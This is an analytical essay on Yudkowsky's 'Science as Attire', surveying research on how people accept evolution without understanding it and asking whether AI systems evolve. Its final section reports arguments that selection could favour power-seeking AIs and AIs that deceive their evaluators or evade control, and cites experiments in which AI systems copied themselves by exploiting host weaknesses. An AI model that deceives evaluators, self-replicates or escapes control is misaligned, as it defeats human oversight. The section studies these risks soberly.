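# Science as Attire: Yudkowsky's essay on scientific words used as group badges

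## What the essay argues and where the idea came from

*Science as Attire* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky about people who use scientific words to show that they belong with scientists, though the words don't change what they expect to see. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 23 August 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement. He and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the blog's posts. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a sister site, Less Wrong, where the essay is now part of a long series of posts known as the Sequences. It is about six hundred words long and relies heavily on other essays he had published in the weeks before.

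### The argument

Yudkowsky starts from the preview of an X-Men film, in which a voice-over says that every human being carries the genetic code "for mutation". One of the mutants, Storm, throws lightning bolts. Yudkowsky points out that this would require biological machinery to generate the electricity, adaptations to protect her from it, and brain circuitry fine enough to control the bolts. Natural selection builds complicated organs through long series of small changes, so an organism that acquired all of this in one generation would refute the theory. Yudkowsky ranks it as a worse blow than fossil rabbits in Precambrian rock, which is hundreds of millions of years older than the first mammals. The film-makers are therefore using the vocabulary of evolution to explain a character who could not exist if the theory were true.

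Yudkowsky calls this "the literary genre of science". The comics use the vocabulary and style of science but lack its models, meaning accounts of how something works that let you judge which outcomes are likely and which are not. In *[SEQ RERUN] Science as Attire* (2011), a thread in which Less Wrong readers revisited the essay, one reader objected that plausible science is not what makes X-Men science fiction. That is probably right about comics, but Yudkowsky uses them only as an introduction. It scares him to think how many people, especially in the media, know science only as a literary genre.

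Yudkowsky then turns to people who firmly believe in evolution and sneer at creationists, but have no idea what evolutionary biology permits and prohibits. They talk about "the next step in the evolution of humanity", as if natural selection had been following a plan. Or they use the word "evolution" for a better chip design, corporations splitting, or humans uploading themselves into computers. "Probably an actual majority" of the people who believe in evolution, he writes, say "because of evolution" in order to be part of the scientific in-crowd, much as one might put on a lab coat. If the in-crowd said "because of intelligent design" instead, he argues, they would say that "just as cheerfully", and what they expect to happen would not change.

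Yudkowsky makes two claims in that passage, one about what believers in evolution know and one about why they say what they say. He applies the word "majority" to both, but his only evidence is people he has met. Surveys can check the claim about knowledge, but the claim about motive is much harder to check.

Yudkowsky briefly makes the same complaint about people who accept modestly capable AI but call strongly superhuman AI "pseudoscience" because it reminds them of apocalyptic literature. He closes by asking readers to pick a scientific idea they are proud of believing but do not use in their work, and to list the future experiences it prohibits. Whatever they can list is what they have really absorbed, and anything else "is probably passwords or attire". Someone who believes in common descent, for example, passes if the discovery of a mammal with a bird's feathers would astonish them.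 The test is demanding, and most educated people would fail it on most of physics.

### Hanson's clothes

The clothing metaphor comes from Hanson's short, undated essay *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, which Yudkowsky credits only loosely, mentioning Hanson's "excellent metaphor". Clothes keep us warm and dry and protect us from injury. They also let us identify with groups and signal wealth, profession and status. The milder the climate, the more we should expect the social role to dominate, because we need less protection from the weather. Hanson argues that beliefs work the same way. They inform our choices, and because other people see and react to them, they also signal who we are. Confidence in the local sports team ties a person to the locality. A belief that UFOs are alien craft can mark an independent thinker, and a belief that UFOs are bunk can mark a scientific education, which is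 what Yudkowsky later calls science as attire.

For beliefs, a mild climate is a subject on which mistakes do the believer little harm and other people take a strong interest. Hanson puts large elections there, along with abstract questions in philosophy, religion and science. Engineering projects and military missions are the opposite case, because a false belief about a bridge or an ambush soon hurts the person who holds it. Evolution belongs in the mild climate for anyone who is not a biologist, since an accountant can be wrong about speciation for a lifetime without being harmed by the mistake.

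Hanson remarks that bikinis might be in fashion in the Arctic if people could wear a parka unseen beneath them. Similarly, if we could say one thing and comfortably believe another, our private beliefs could simply be our best estimates. Most of us find that hard to do, so the social role of beliefs conflicts with their role as estimates. Hanson does not conclude that people should be taught out of this, because he thinks it far from obvious that they give the social role too much weight, given what they want. He would rather look for other ways for people to show their concern or independence, and for institutions, such as academic journals, in which social pressure favours accuracy.

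In *Belief as Attire*, published on 2 August 2007, three weeks before *Science as Attire*, Yudkowsky separates "proper" beliefs, which control what a person anticipates, from "improper" ones, which do not. A proper belief can be false or even irrational. For example, parents who expect prayer to cure their sick baby hold a proper belief, and events can prove them wrong. He had already counted believing that it is good to believe something, professing a creed, and cheering for a side as improper beliefs. *Belief as Attire* adds belief as group identification, which he compares to a priest's vestments or a Jewish skullcap.

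Yudkowsky changed the metaphor he took from Hanson. For Hanson, the same belief has both a practical and a social role, in proportions that depend on circumstances. Yudkowsky sorts beliefs into kinds and says the improper kinds are arguably "not belief at all". When he discusses evolution, he writes that, for the people he has in mind, the phrase's "only purpose" is to identify with a tribe. Hanson's version is easier to defend, since a person may enjoy the company that a belief in evolution brings while still expecting a few things because of it.

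The change let Yudkowsky explain why people are passionate about such beliefs. He suspects that people who have merely talked themselves into a creed have trouble feeling strongly about it, whereas people feel very strongly about belonging to a group, and that feeling carries over to the group's beliefs. His example is the American habit after September 2001 of calling the hijackers cowards. Mentioning their courage, even to describe how they saw themselves, marked the speaker as siding with the enemy. One commenter answered that the hijackers might be cowardly in a reasonable sense of the word, and that a statement isn't wrong just because it is the American thing to say. This is correct, and it applies to evolution too, which is no less true when people use it as a group badge.

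In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief as Attire* (2011), a reader who thought the essay only described a category asked whether the idea of attire rules anything out. Another reader offered two predictions that a psychologist could test. People should profess improper beliefs more often when those beliefs identify them with a group they want to be in, and they should profess such beliefs with more passion than improper beliefs that don't identify them with any group.

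### Passwords

The other word in the essay's closing line, "password", comes from Yudkowsky's *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), published the day before. At nine he had read popular physics books and knew that light, sound and matter were waves, and he took pride in his scientific literacy. Years later he met the wave equation in Richard Feynman's lectures. He could follow the derivation but could not see why the equation was true, so he thought about it on and off for three days until it looked obvious. He realised only then that he had never known what physicists meant by "wave". He had been repeating a password, a phrase that earns approval as the right answer even though the speaker lacks the model that would give it meaning.

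His other illustration is a metal plate beside a hot radiator. Students find that the side nearer the radiator is cooler, and offer "heat conduction" as the reason. The instructor had turned the plate round before they came in. Yudkowsky says the students' answer is not a hypothesis about the plate. Some readers replied that it is a perfectly good hypothesis about the teacher. These readers have a point, since the students expect the answer to earn a nod or a good mark, even though they have no expectations about the metal.

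Passwords and attire are meant for different audiences. A student gives a password to someone who marks answers, and may not want to pass for a scientist. A person who wears a belief as attire shows it to friends and rivals, often when nobody has asked a question. The same sentence can serve both purposes, as "light is waves" did for the proud nine-year-old. The parents who expect prayer to work differ from both because their belief commits them to a prediction about what will happen.

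### What it means to constrain anticipation

These distinctions rest on a rule from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, which is to ask what any belief leads you to anticipate. If the answer is nothing, the belief "permits anything to happen to you. It floats." A belief constrains anticipation when it makes some observations more likely and others less likely.

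Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A flat hypothesis gives each outcome a probability of 10%. A sharp hypothesis gives 45% each to outcomes three and four, and 1.25% to each of the other eight. An observer starts with half their confidence on each hypothesis, then sees the result.

| What happens | Flat hypothesis gave it | Sharp hypothesis gave it | Confidence in the sharp hypothesis afterwards |
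|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome three (or four) | 10% | 45% | 82% |
| Any one of the other eight | 10% | 1.25% | 11% |

If outcome three occurs, the odds move from even to 4.5 to 1 in favor of the sharp hypothesis, because it gave that outcome 4.5 times the probability that the flat one did. If outcome nine occurs, the odds move from even to 8 to 1 in favor of the flat one. The flat hypothesis gains only when the sharp one gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Someone who would say "because of evolution" after any of the ten outcomes is no better off than someone who holds the flat hypothesis, and has not stated any probabilities in advance.

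The arithmetic also settles an objection from the comments on *Science as Attire*. A reader pointed out that the probability of a Storm mutation is not zero, and that a theory on which everything is possible can still make some things much likelier than others. Yudkowsky agreed that nothing has a probability of zero. But when a hypothesis gave an observed event a sufficiently tiny probability, he wrote, we call the hypothesis falsified, "because even maximum entropy does better". Maximum entropy here means the flat hypothesis, held by someone who has no idea which outcome is coming. Suppose the sharp hypothesis gives outcome nine one chance in a billion, and outcome nine occurs. The flat hypothesis gave it one chance in ten, so it beats the sharp hypothesis by a hundred million to one. Evolutionary biology "prohibits" Storm in the same sense, by giving her mutation a tiny probability rather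 than a probability of zero.

If prohibition is a matter of degree, as the reader's remark suggests, then so is understanding, though Yudkowsky did not take up this point. Someone with a hazy grasp of the theory might put 15% on each of outcomes three and four and 8.75% on each of the rest. When outcome three occurs, that person does better than the flat hypothesis by 1.5 to 1, a small advantage. The essay's last line leaves little room for such people, though there are surely many of them.

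### Is it sensible to take science on trust?

The best defence of the people Yudkowsky criticises came from a commenter called Stuart, very probably Stuart Armstrong. Another commenter addresses Stuart as a contributor to the blog, and Armstrong is the only Stuart among the eight people listed in *misc meta*, a housekeeping thread there, as having ten or more posts. Stuart wrote that science has proved its myths by putting men on the moon and mobile phones in people's pockets, and by curing diseases. He concluded that, unless he is willing to look into a question himself, he should believe most of what scientists claim and defer to press stories about science that nobody contradicts. He granted that this turns science into a literary genre, but saw no other real option.

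Yudkowsky replied that he objected to exactly this, writing that "Science is not just magic that works." He said people were learning science as though it were merely a true religion, including its passwords and attire. Stuart agreed that learning science as magic is a disaster, but maintained that "science as magic that works" is a sensible view for people who won't learn science at all, and gives them an easy way to assess claims.

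After that concession, their positions are close. Yudkowsky worries about people who have studied science and learned only phrases, while Stuart is advising people who won't study it. Stuart's rule is weakest where it relies on the press. Someone in the thread had noticed that newspapers report scientists attacking creationism but never common misconceptions about evolution. Yudkowsky insisted that scientists do attack those misconceptions and said the press reports selectively. If so, a reader who trusts every uncontradicted story will pick up the misconceptions along with the theory.

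Still, deference is a stronger objection to the essay than Yudkowsky's reply allows. His evidence that people wear evolution as attire is that they would say "intelligent design" if the scientific in-crowd did. But anyone who sincerely defers to scientists would do the same, with good reason, since in that imagined world the people with the track record would be saying it. We therefore can't use the thought experiment to distinguish deference from attire. We would have to see whom believers follow when scientists say something unwelcome to the believers' own circle, and such cases are rare when the circle admires science.

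### Pride as a warning sign

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments on *Belief as Attire*. Hanson thought this bias might be especially easy to identify. He suggested asking whether you feel proud that a belief associates you with some group and, if you do, lowering your confidence in it. Another reader asked whether that included the belief that the scientific method is the best way to understand the world. Someone replied that it absolutely did, and that they were prepared to multiply their doubt by a thousand. A doubt of one in a million would then become one in a thousand, so a well-supported belief can remain very likely even after a drastic discount.

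Yudkowsky preferred "recalculate your reasons" to "weaken your confidence", arguing that you "can't literally shift a probability estimate because it makes you feel proud". Hanson answered that you can and should. He agreed that recalculating might work even better, but said it would often take too much effort and be unreliable.

Hanson is right in principle. Suppose a person's record shows that 90% of the claims they held at 90% confidence without pride were true, but only 75% of those they held at 90% confidence with pride. They should then give the next such claim they are proud of about 75%. Their pride doesn't affect the facts, but it is evidence about how they became so confident. A third commenter made the same point about a belief-forming robot, for which "pride" might simply be the label for a probable flaw in the calculation. Real people seldom have such a record, though, and without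 one it is hard to say how large the discount should be. Yudkowsky's advice to recalculate at least gives them something to do, but the person recalculating is the same one whose pride caused the problem. He followed this advice himself three weeks later at the end of *Science as Attire*, where he asks readers which scientific idea they are proud of believing and then has them look for what it rules out.

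## What people who accept evolution know about it

### Storm in numbers

Yudkowsky says that Storm would refute evolutionary biology, but he gives no figures. In 2012 Augustine Kong and colleagues compared the DNA of 78 children in Iceland with that of their parents, and found about 1.2 new mutations per hundred million letters of DNA in each generation. Suppose an ability depends on particular letters changing into particular other letters. A mutation can turn a letter into any of three others, so only about a third of the mutations at the right spot are the right ones. A child has two copies of the genome, and the change may happen in either. The chance of one specified new change in a child is about 2 × 1.2 ÷ 3 in a hundred million, or one in 125 million. If mutations occur independently, the chance of two specified changes at once is that number squared, and the chance of three is that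 number cubed. For comparison, the Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born.

| Specified new changes in one child | Chance per birth | Expected cases among all humans ever born |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 125 million | about 940 |
| Two | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000075 |
| Three | 1 in 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.00000000000006 |

The odds are about 17 trillion to one against any human ever having had all three changes. The calculation is rough, because some letters mutate much more readily than others and neighbouring letters sometimes change together. It also assumes that only one set of three changes would work, but even if a million sets would, the odds would still be about 17 million to one against.

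Natural selection avoids this problem because the changes can happen one at a time. If the first change helps its carriers, it can spread until nearly everyone has it, and the second then has to appear in only one of them. With about 130 million births a year, any specific change now appears roughly once a year. But each change has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears.

A working electric organ needs far more than three changes. The electric eel's organs are modified muscle, made of thousands of flattened cells in series that each add about 0.15 volts. Its ancestors had to evolve altered membrane proteins, a new arrangement of the cells, and nerves that fire them all at once. Storm would also need a body that could survive the discharge. Air breaks down at around three million volts per metre, so a one-metre spark from her hand would take some twenty million such cells.

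A single mutation can still have dramatic effects when the machinery already exists. One well-known mutation makes fruit flies grow legs where their antennae should be, but flies already had the genes for legs. According to one commenter on the essay, the comics explain the mutants' powers in a similar way, by saying that prehistoric aliens hid them in human DNA. A single mutation could then give Storm her powers, but only because the aliens had designed them.

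### What accepters get wrong

People can be astonished by a woman who throws lightning without knowing this arithmetic. Yudkowsky claims that their astonishment would not come from a belief in evolution. Whether he is right depends on how believers think evolution works.

In *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (2006), the psychologist Shtulman distinguished two ideas of evolution. In Darwin's theory, individuals differ by chance, some leave more offspring than others, and so the make-up of the population shifts. Many of Darwin's predecessors and contemporaries thought that a species has an essence that changes over time, so all its members improve together. Shtulman calls this "transformational" reasoning. He gave thirty questions to 42 high-school and college students at Harvard's summer school and to three biologists, and told them to answer according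 to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it.

One question described woodpeckers with one-inch beaks whose only food lives an inch and a half under the bark, and asked whether a chick was likely to have a longer beak than its parents. Of the 45 participants, 36% said yes, because the birds need longer beaks, while 42% said that neither a longer nor a shorter beak was more likely, because mutations are random. Another question asked which explanation of a basketball team's better season most resembled Darwin's theory. About half correctly chose the one in which more people had tried out for the same number of places. The others chose explanations in which the existing players had grown, practised harder or improved with time. Only 38% said that humans share a common ancestor with all nine organisms on a list that ran from lemurs to daffodils.

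Nineteen students reasoned transformationally throughout. Fifteen more did so on most topics but knew that acquired traits are not inherited and that survival matters to adaptation. Shtulman thinks these fifteen had fitted "survival of the fittest" into a theory where it does not belong, which comes close to what Yudkowsky calls a password. The other eight, like the three biologists, reasoned much as Darwin did. Yet twelve of the nineteen transformationists endorsed Darwin's theory, and one of the eight denied that evolution had happened. Students who understood natural selection were no more likely to endorse it, though a sample of 42 could easily miss a weak relation.

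These results support Yudkowsky's claim that people can accept evolution without understanding it, but count against his claim that their belief doesn't shape what they anticipate. A student who expects the chick to have a longer beak could discover the mistake by measuring it. The transformationists' errors were also consistent across topics as different as moths, maize and bacteria. In Yudkowsky's terms, they hold a proper belief that is false. That belief may even rule out Storm, since some of them said that one generation is too short for a longer beak to evolve.

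A larger survey gives a better idea of how common the ignorance is. For *No Missing Link* (2018), by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,100 people chosen to match the US population in July 2016. A 26-point test covered inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation. The questions asked what scientists think, so that people who reject the theory could still show that they knew it. At the end, respondents chose one of four accounts of how plants and animals came to exist.

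| View of how plants and animals arose | Average score out of 26 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 | 45% |
| Natural processes, guided by God throughout | 12.3 | 47% |
| Natural processes, which God set up and then left alone | 14.3 | 55% |
| Natural processes entirely | 15.2 | 58% |

With a pass mark of 60%, 68% of the sample failed. In a later *Erratum* (2018), the researchers applied the 70% threshold from their original plan, and 85% failed. People who accepted evolution without any role for God averaged 58%, which is below both thresholds. Any pass mark is a convention, however, and this group's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so perhaps half of them passed at 60%. Yudkowsky's "actual majority" is therefore a reasonable guess if it refers to people who could not pass a basic test. The 58% average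 does not support his stronger claim that they have "no idea" what the theory permits.

In the same data, people who accept evolution know more about it than creationists do. Each extra point on the test multiplied the odds of choosing the wholly natural account over the creationist one by 1.22, so ten points multiplied them by about seven. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after the researchers controlled for religiosity, political ideology, age, gender and education, although it improved the model only modestly. The survey cannot show that knowledge leads people to accept evolution, because people who already accept it may then learn more about it.

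Earlier studies had often found little or no relation between knowledge and acceptance. *No Missing Link* cites Bishop and Anderson (1990), who found that only 31% of their students understood topics in natural selection, and that understanding and belief did not go together. Weisberg and her colleagues attributed the difference to their more finely graded test, their avoidance of questions about humans, and the wider choice of answers. Another study, *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance*, tested students before any teaching and found that accepting evolution had a correlation of 0.24 with understanding it and 0.42 with understanding genetics. The relation looks real but weak, and many people accept the theory without understanding it.

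### A badge for disbelievers

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, went further in a 2014 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group on how cultural loyalties affect beliefs about science. He wrote that believing in evolution has zero correlation with understanding it, and that neither believers nor disbelievers are likely to give a passing account of natural selection. The claim of zero correlation now looks too strong. His main argument is that answers to the standard survey question, which asks whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, measure cultural identity, above all religion, rather than scientific knowledge.

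His evidence comes from a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. On the standard question, 55% answered "true", but 81% did when he added "According to the theory of evolution" at the beginning. He also measured the respondents' general grasp of science. Fairly secular people with a better grasp were more likely to call the standard statement true, while people who were more religious than average were no more likely to do so if they had a better grasp, and if anything slightly less. With the added phrase, the proportion answering "true" rose with scientific knowledge in both groups.

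The General Social Survey of US adults had tested the same change in 2012. According to the National Center for Science Education's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*, 48% said "true" to the plain statement and 72% to the one with the phrase. A similar addition raised the figure for the Big Bang from 39% to 60%. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, cautions in *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) that mentioning the theory might simply prompt people to give the right answer. It therefore checked each version against nine other questions about scientific facts. People who got the plain evolution question right scored 1.1 points higher on those nine than people who got it wrong. The gap was 1.7 points for the version with the phrase, so that version seems to be the better measure of knowledge.

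Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026), in *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, ran a similar experiment at a private religious university in the western United States. They asked 769 biology students how far they agreed with five statements about evolution, and for half the students they began each statement with "According to science". The phrase raised the average score from 23.2 to 24.2 out of 30, while acceptance of evolution was nearly the same in both groups. The gain is small, but the scale may understate what the students knew because it measures agreement. Graduating seniors at the same university score in the 96th percentile nationally on the evolution section of a standard biology exam, although acceptance there is only 60% to 75% on the usual measures.

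This is good evidence that people use evolution as a badge, but it mostly concerns people other than those Yudkowsky was writing about. The added phrase changes the answers of people who know what the theory says but decline to affirm it, whereas he was writing about people who profess belief in evolution without that knowledge. Someone who answers "true" to both versions might be a biologist, a trusting newspaper reader or a person who wants to look scientific, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Answering the easier version correctly doesn't show much understanding either. Kahan notes that nearly everyone with even a middling grasp of science gets it right, and a person can know that the theory says humans developed from earlier animals without knowing anything about selection.

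### When scientific words feel like an explanation

Scientific words may also persuade people who have no group to impress. Deena Weisberg wrote about this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), eight years before the evolution survey. She and her colleagues described psychological findings to people and followed each with either a sound explanation or one that merely restated the finding. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and the bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. Another version added that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe involved in self-knowledge, but the explanation was still circular. Ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but experts did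 not.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 385 college students in four experiments. Irrelevant neuroscience again made explanations more appealing, including good ones, and pictures of brain scans did not add to the appeal. The neuroscience also worked better than irrelevant material from the social sciences or from prestigious sciences such as physics. If the students had been responding to scientific prestige, physics should have worked at least as well. The researchers suspect that people regard the brain as the right place to look for explanations of the mind. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a broader version of the effect, in which people preferred explanations that referred to a more basic science, even when it was irrelevant.

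"Because of evolution" could plausibly satisfy people in a similar way, since evolution is the right place to look for explanations of living things. But none of these experiments tested that phrase, and evolution does not explain organisms in terms of smaller parts, as neuroscience explains minds.

### Four explanations of the same ignorance

A person who accepts evolution but cannot explain it may be using the belief as a group badge, deferring to scientists, misunderstanding the theory in good faith, or enjoying the feeling of having been given an explanation. Yudkowsky mainly considers the first possibility. The four can occur together, but we would expect different things from each.

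In the 2018 survey, people who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it, even after controlling for religion and politics. We would not expect this if the belief were only a badge. A defender of the essay could answer that better-informed people are also better at learning what their circle expects them to say, and the survey can't rule this out. Still, the result makes "only purpose" hard to defend as a description of believers in general.

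People also accept scientific claims that aren't tied to any group, which supports the deference explanation. Pigliucci (2007), in *Acceptance of science is made difficult by innate psychological biases*, a blog post published three months before Yudkowsky's essay, observed that hardly anyone doubts the Earth is round, though probably few could say how we know. Believing this doesn't get anyone into an in-crowd, yet people understand the reasons for it about as poorly as they understand evolution. *No Missing Link* found that people who thought scientific evidence a good reason to believe something were more likely to accept evolution, and that general scientific knowledge and reasoning predicted acceptance about as well as knowledge of evolution did. We should expect this if people who know some science trust biologists about the rest. Kahan also defends such trust, because anyone who wants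 to live decently has to accept far more science than they can understand. He finds it embarrassing only when believers who don't understand evolution treat their belief as proof of superior comprehension, which is very nearly Yudkowsky's complaint about people who sneer at creationists.

Honest misunderstanding best explains the particular mistakes people make. Someone who only wanted to signal membership wouldn't need a coherent wrong theory, and Shtulman's students had one, though probably few of them had thought about such questions before. His findings are weaker evidence of why they endorsed Darwin. They may have trusted that the theory was true and filled in its contents themselves. This combination of deference and misunderstanding seems to me the most likely explanation for most people who accept evolution.

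The feeling of having received an explanation has the least direct evidence, because no experiment has tested the word "evolution" itself. It would help explain why people who say "because of evolution" so seldom notice that anything is missing, which the other three don't explain.

Nobody appears to have tested Yudkowsky's claim that people who believe in evolution would "just as cheerfully" say "because of intelligent design" if the scientific in-crowd did. The experiments with added phrases don't test it, because they vary the question rather than what scientists say. Even if believers did switch, the result would be hard to interpret, because intelligent design also appeals to people for other reasons. Lombrozo, Shtulman and Weisberg (2006), in *The Intelligent Design controversy*, trace its intuitive appeal to misconceptions about science and morality as much as to misconceptions about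 evolution.

A workable test would need an unfamiliar biological claim on which participants have no settled view. Researchers could tell some participants that specialists accept the claim while their friends scoff at it, and tell others the reverse. Participants who defer to science should follow the specialists, and those who wear science as attire should follow their friends. The researchers could then ask everyone what they would expect to see if the claim were true, and check whether the side they took affected their answers.

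## "Evolution" and "emergence" as explanations of AI

### Is there evolution outside biology?

In *Science as Attire*, Yudkowsky is most annoyed by people who use "evolution" for things that biology doesn't cover, such as better chip designs and companies that split. Some commenters objected. One pointed out that the English word is older than the theory and can simply mean gradual change. Another used it as shorthand for a process in which variants appear and the better ones survive, with human ideas replacing random mutations. Yudkowsky replied that he was complaining about people who reason that corporations split, therefore reproduce, therefore evolve. "There is no 'general evolution'," he wrote, only the biological kind, and "small incremental changes over time" describes an effect that still needs a cause.

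Yudkowsky is right that gradual change explains nothing by itself. But his claim that only biology has evolution does not fit well with *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, an essay he published three months later. It responds to Perry Metzger, who had argued that limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure, so natural selection would continue indefinitely. To address how much pressure there would be, Yudkowsky uses George Price's equation, which does not mention DNA or living things.

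### The Price equation

In the equation's simplest form, the change in a population's average for some trait over one generation equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Relative fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves, divided by the population's average. The covariance is the average of the trait multiplied by relative fitness, minus the product of their separate averages.

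Suppose half the members of a population have a trait and leave three copies each, while the other half lack it and leave one copy each. If the trait is scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its average is 0.5. The average individual leaves two copies, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. Trait times relative fitness is 1.5 for half the population and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.75. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.5 × 1, leaves a covariance of 0.25, which equals the rise in the trait's share from 0.5 to 0.75.

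This assumes faithful copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the full equation, which adds an inheritance term for the average difference between offspring and their parents. Suppose the offspring inherit nothing and each has a 50% chance of getting the trait. Three-quarters of them have parents with the trait and on average score 0.5 lower than those parents. The remaining quarter on average score 0.5 higher than theirs. The inheritance term is therefore −0.375 + 0.125 = −0.25, which cancels the effect of selection and leaves the share at 0.5.

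Real cases often lie in between. In the middle column below, one offspring in five copies its parent, and a coin toss decides each of the other four.

| Generation | Faithful copying | One in five copies its parent | No inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 55.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 55.8% | 50% |

With weak inheritance, the trait stalls at about 56%, however long selection continues. Yudkowsky thinks corporations inherit traits weakly because a company's character depends largely on its senior people, who cannot be duplicated when the company splits. DNA is copied so accurately that a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations, and another gene can then build on it. Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies, but he credits companies' complicated features to the people who designed them.

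He also considers nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that copy themselves. They could copy faithfully for thousands of generations, but engineers could encrypt their instructions so that any error would scramble the whole program, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. He says that complex adaptations need substantial variation in both characteristics and reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, faithful inheritance, frequent births, and many repetitions to evolve.

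One commenter replied that a disaster wouldn't require anything complex to evolve. If a mutation disabled the off-switch in a single nanodevice, its descendants could overrun everything after one step of selection.

A machine that met Yudkowsky's conditions would evolve, whatever it was made of, so his readers were right that evolution can occur outside biology. His complaint still applies to people who can't say what the copies inherit, how faithfully they inherit it, and why some variants leave more copies than others. Citing the Price equation isn't enough, because the full equation is true of any population, including one of corporations, and it yields predictions only when someone supplies the numbers.

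### Claims that AI evolves

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that he relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better, and offspring inherit the difference. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expected advanced AIs to become selfish and seek power.

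Hendrycks has a model, but Lewontin's conditions determine only whether selection occurs, not what it favours. If developers and customers copy obedient systems three times as often as disobedient ones, the arithmetic above makes obedience spread from 50% to 75%. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument from domestication, since breeders have often selected animals for docility. They also consider AI a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because developers borrow ideas across lineages, redesign systems in large leaps, and partly foresee the results. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

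Harris's theory allows for large leaps. Each AI program designs its successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give them, which determines their fitness. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the inheritance term can outweigh selection, and fitness need not rise. If every program designs exactly one successor, humans have nothing to choose between, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris's proof that fitness approaches the highest reachable level relies on further assumptions, chiefly that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

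He also shows that if deceiving human evaluators earns an AI more resources than its real ability would, evolution selects for both ability and deception. The theory assumes that deception has this advantage, and only evidence about real evaluations can show whether it does. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement.

That remedy works only if the tasks measure the right thing, as Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, make clear. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and the environment rewards one or the other at random. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its members choose it. A lineage that splits evenly typically grows about 18% less in each generation. Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly a population can eliminate such losses in three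 ways:

- **Darwinian evolution:** individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start.
- **Lamarckian evolution:** individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so the population need not wait for a rare type to spread.
- **Agent-directed evolution:** individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough.

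Someone who says that AI "evolves" without specifying which of these cases they mean hasn't said how fast it evolves. In the agent-directed case, if the evaluator has the wrong target, more searching brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

In April 2026, the dispute over how far AI is already Darwinian reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why they worry even about breeding. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape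 control, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might. Imperfect control also selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Boudry answered in a letter to the journal that such AI is domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he accepts that selection works as well in silicon as in carbon, but thinks the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he compares AI with a moth whose wings mimic something else. The moth's genes spread if the trick works, but a deployed language model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He concludes that language models only appear to deceive.

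Boudry's contrast with the moth is fair for a model already in use, but it leaves out selection between models. Developers test models before deciding which to release and build on. A model that misled its testers could therefore leave more successors, even if humans fully control reproduction. Nobody in the exchange measures how often this happens.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complicated AIs by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. They did, but their failures were not catastrophic. The three researchers also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They grant that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution,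 but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

The remaining disagreement is about how close that is. Evolutionary theory can't settle it because, as with the nanodevice that lost its off-switch, the first escape would not need a long evolutionary history. Computer security is a better guide to the chance of an escape, while evolutionary theory can help predict what the escaped copies would be like after many generations.

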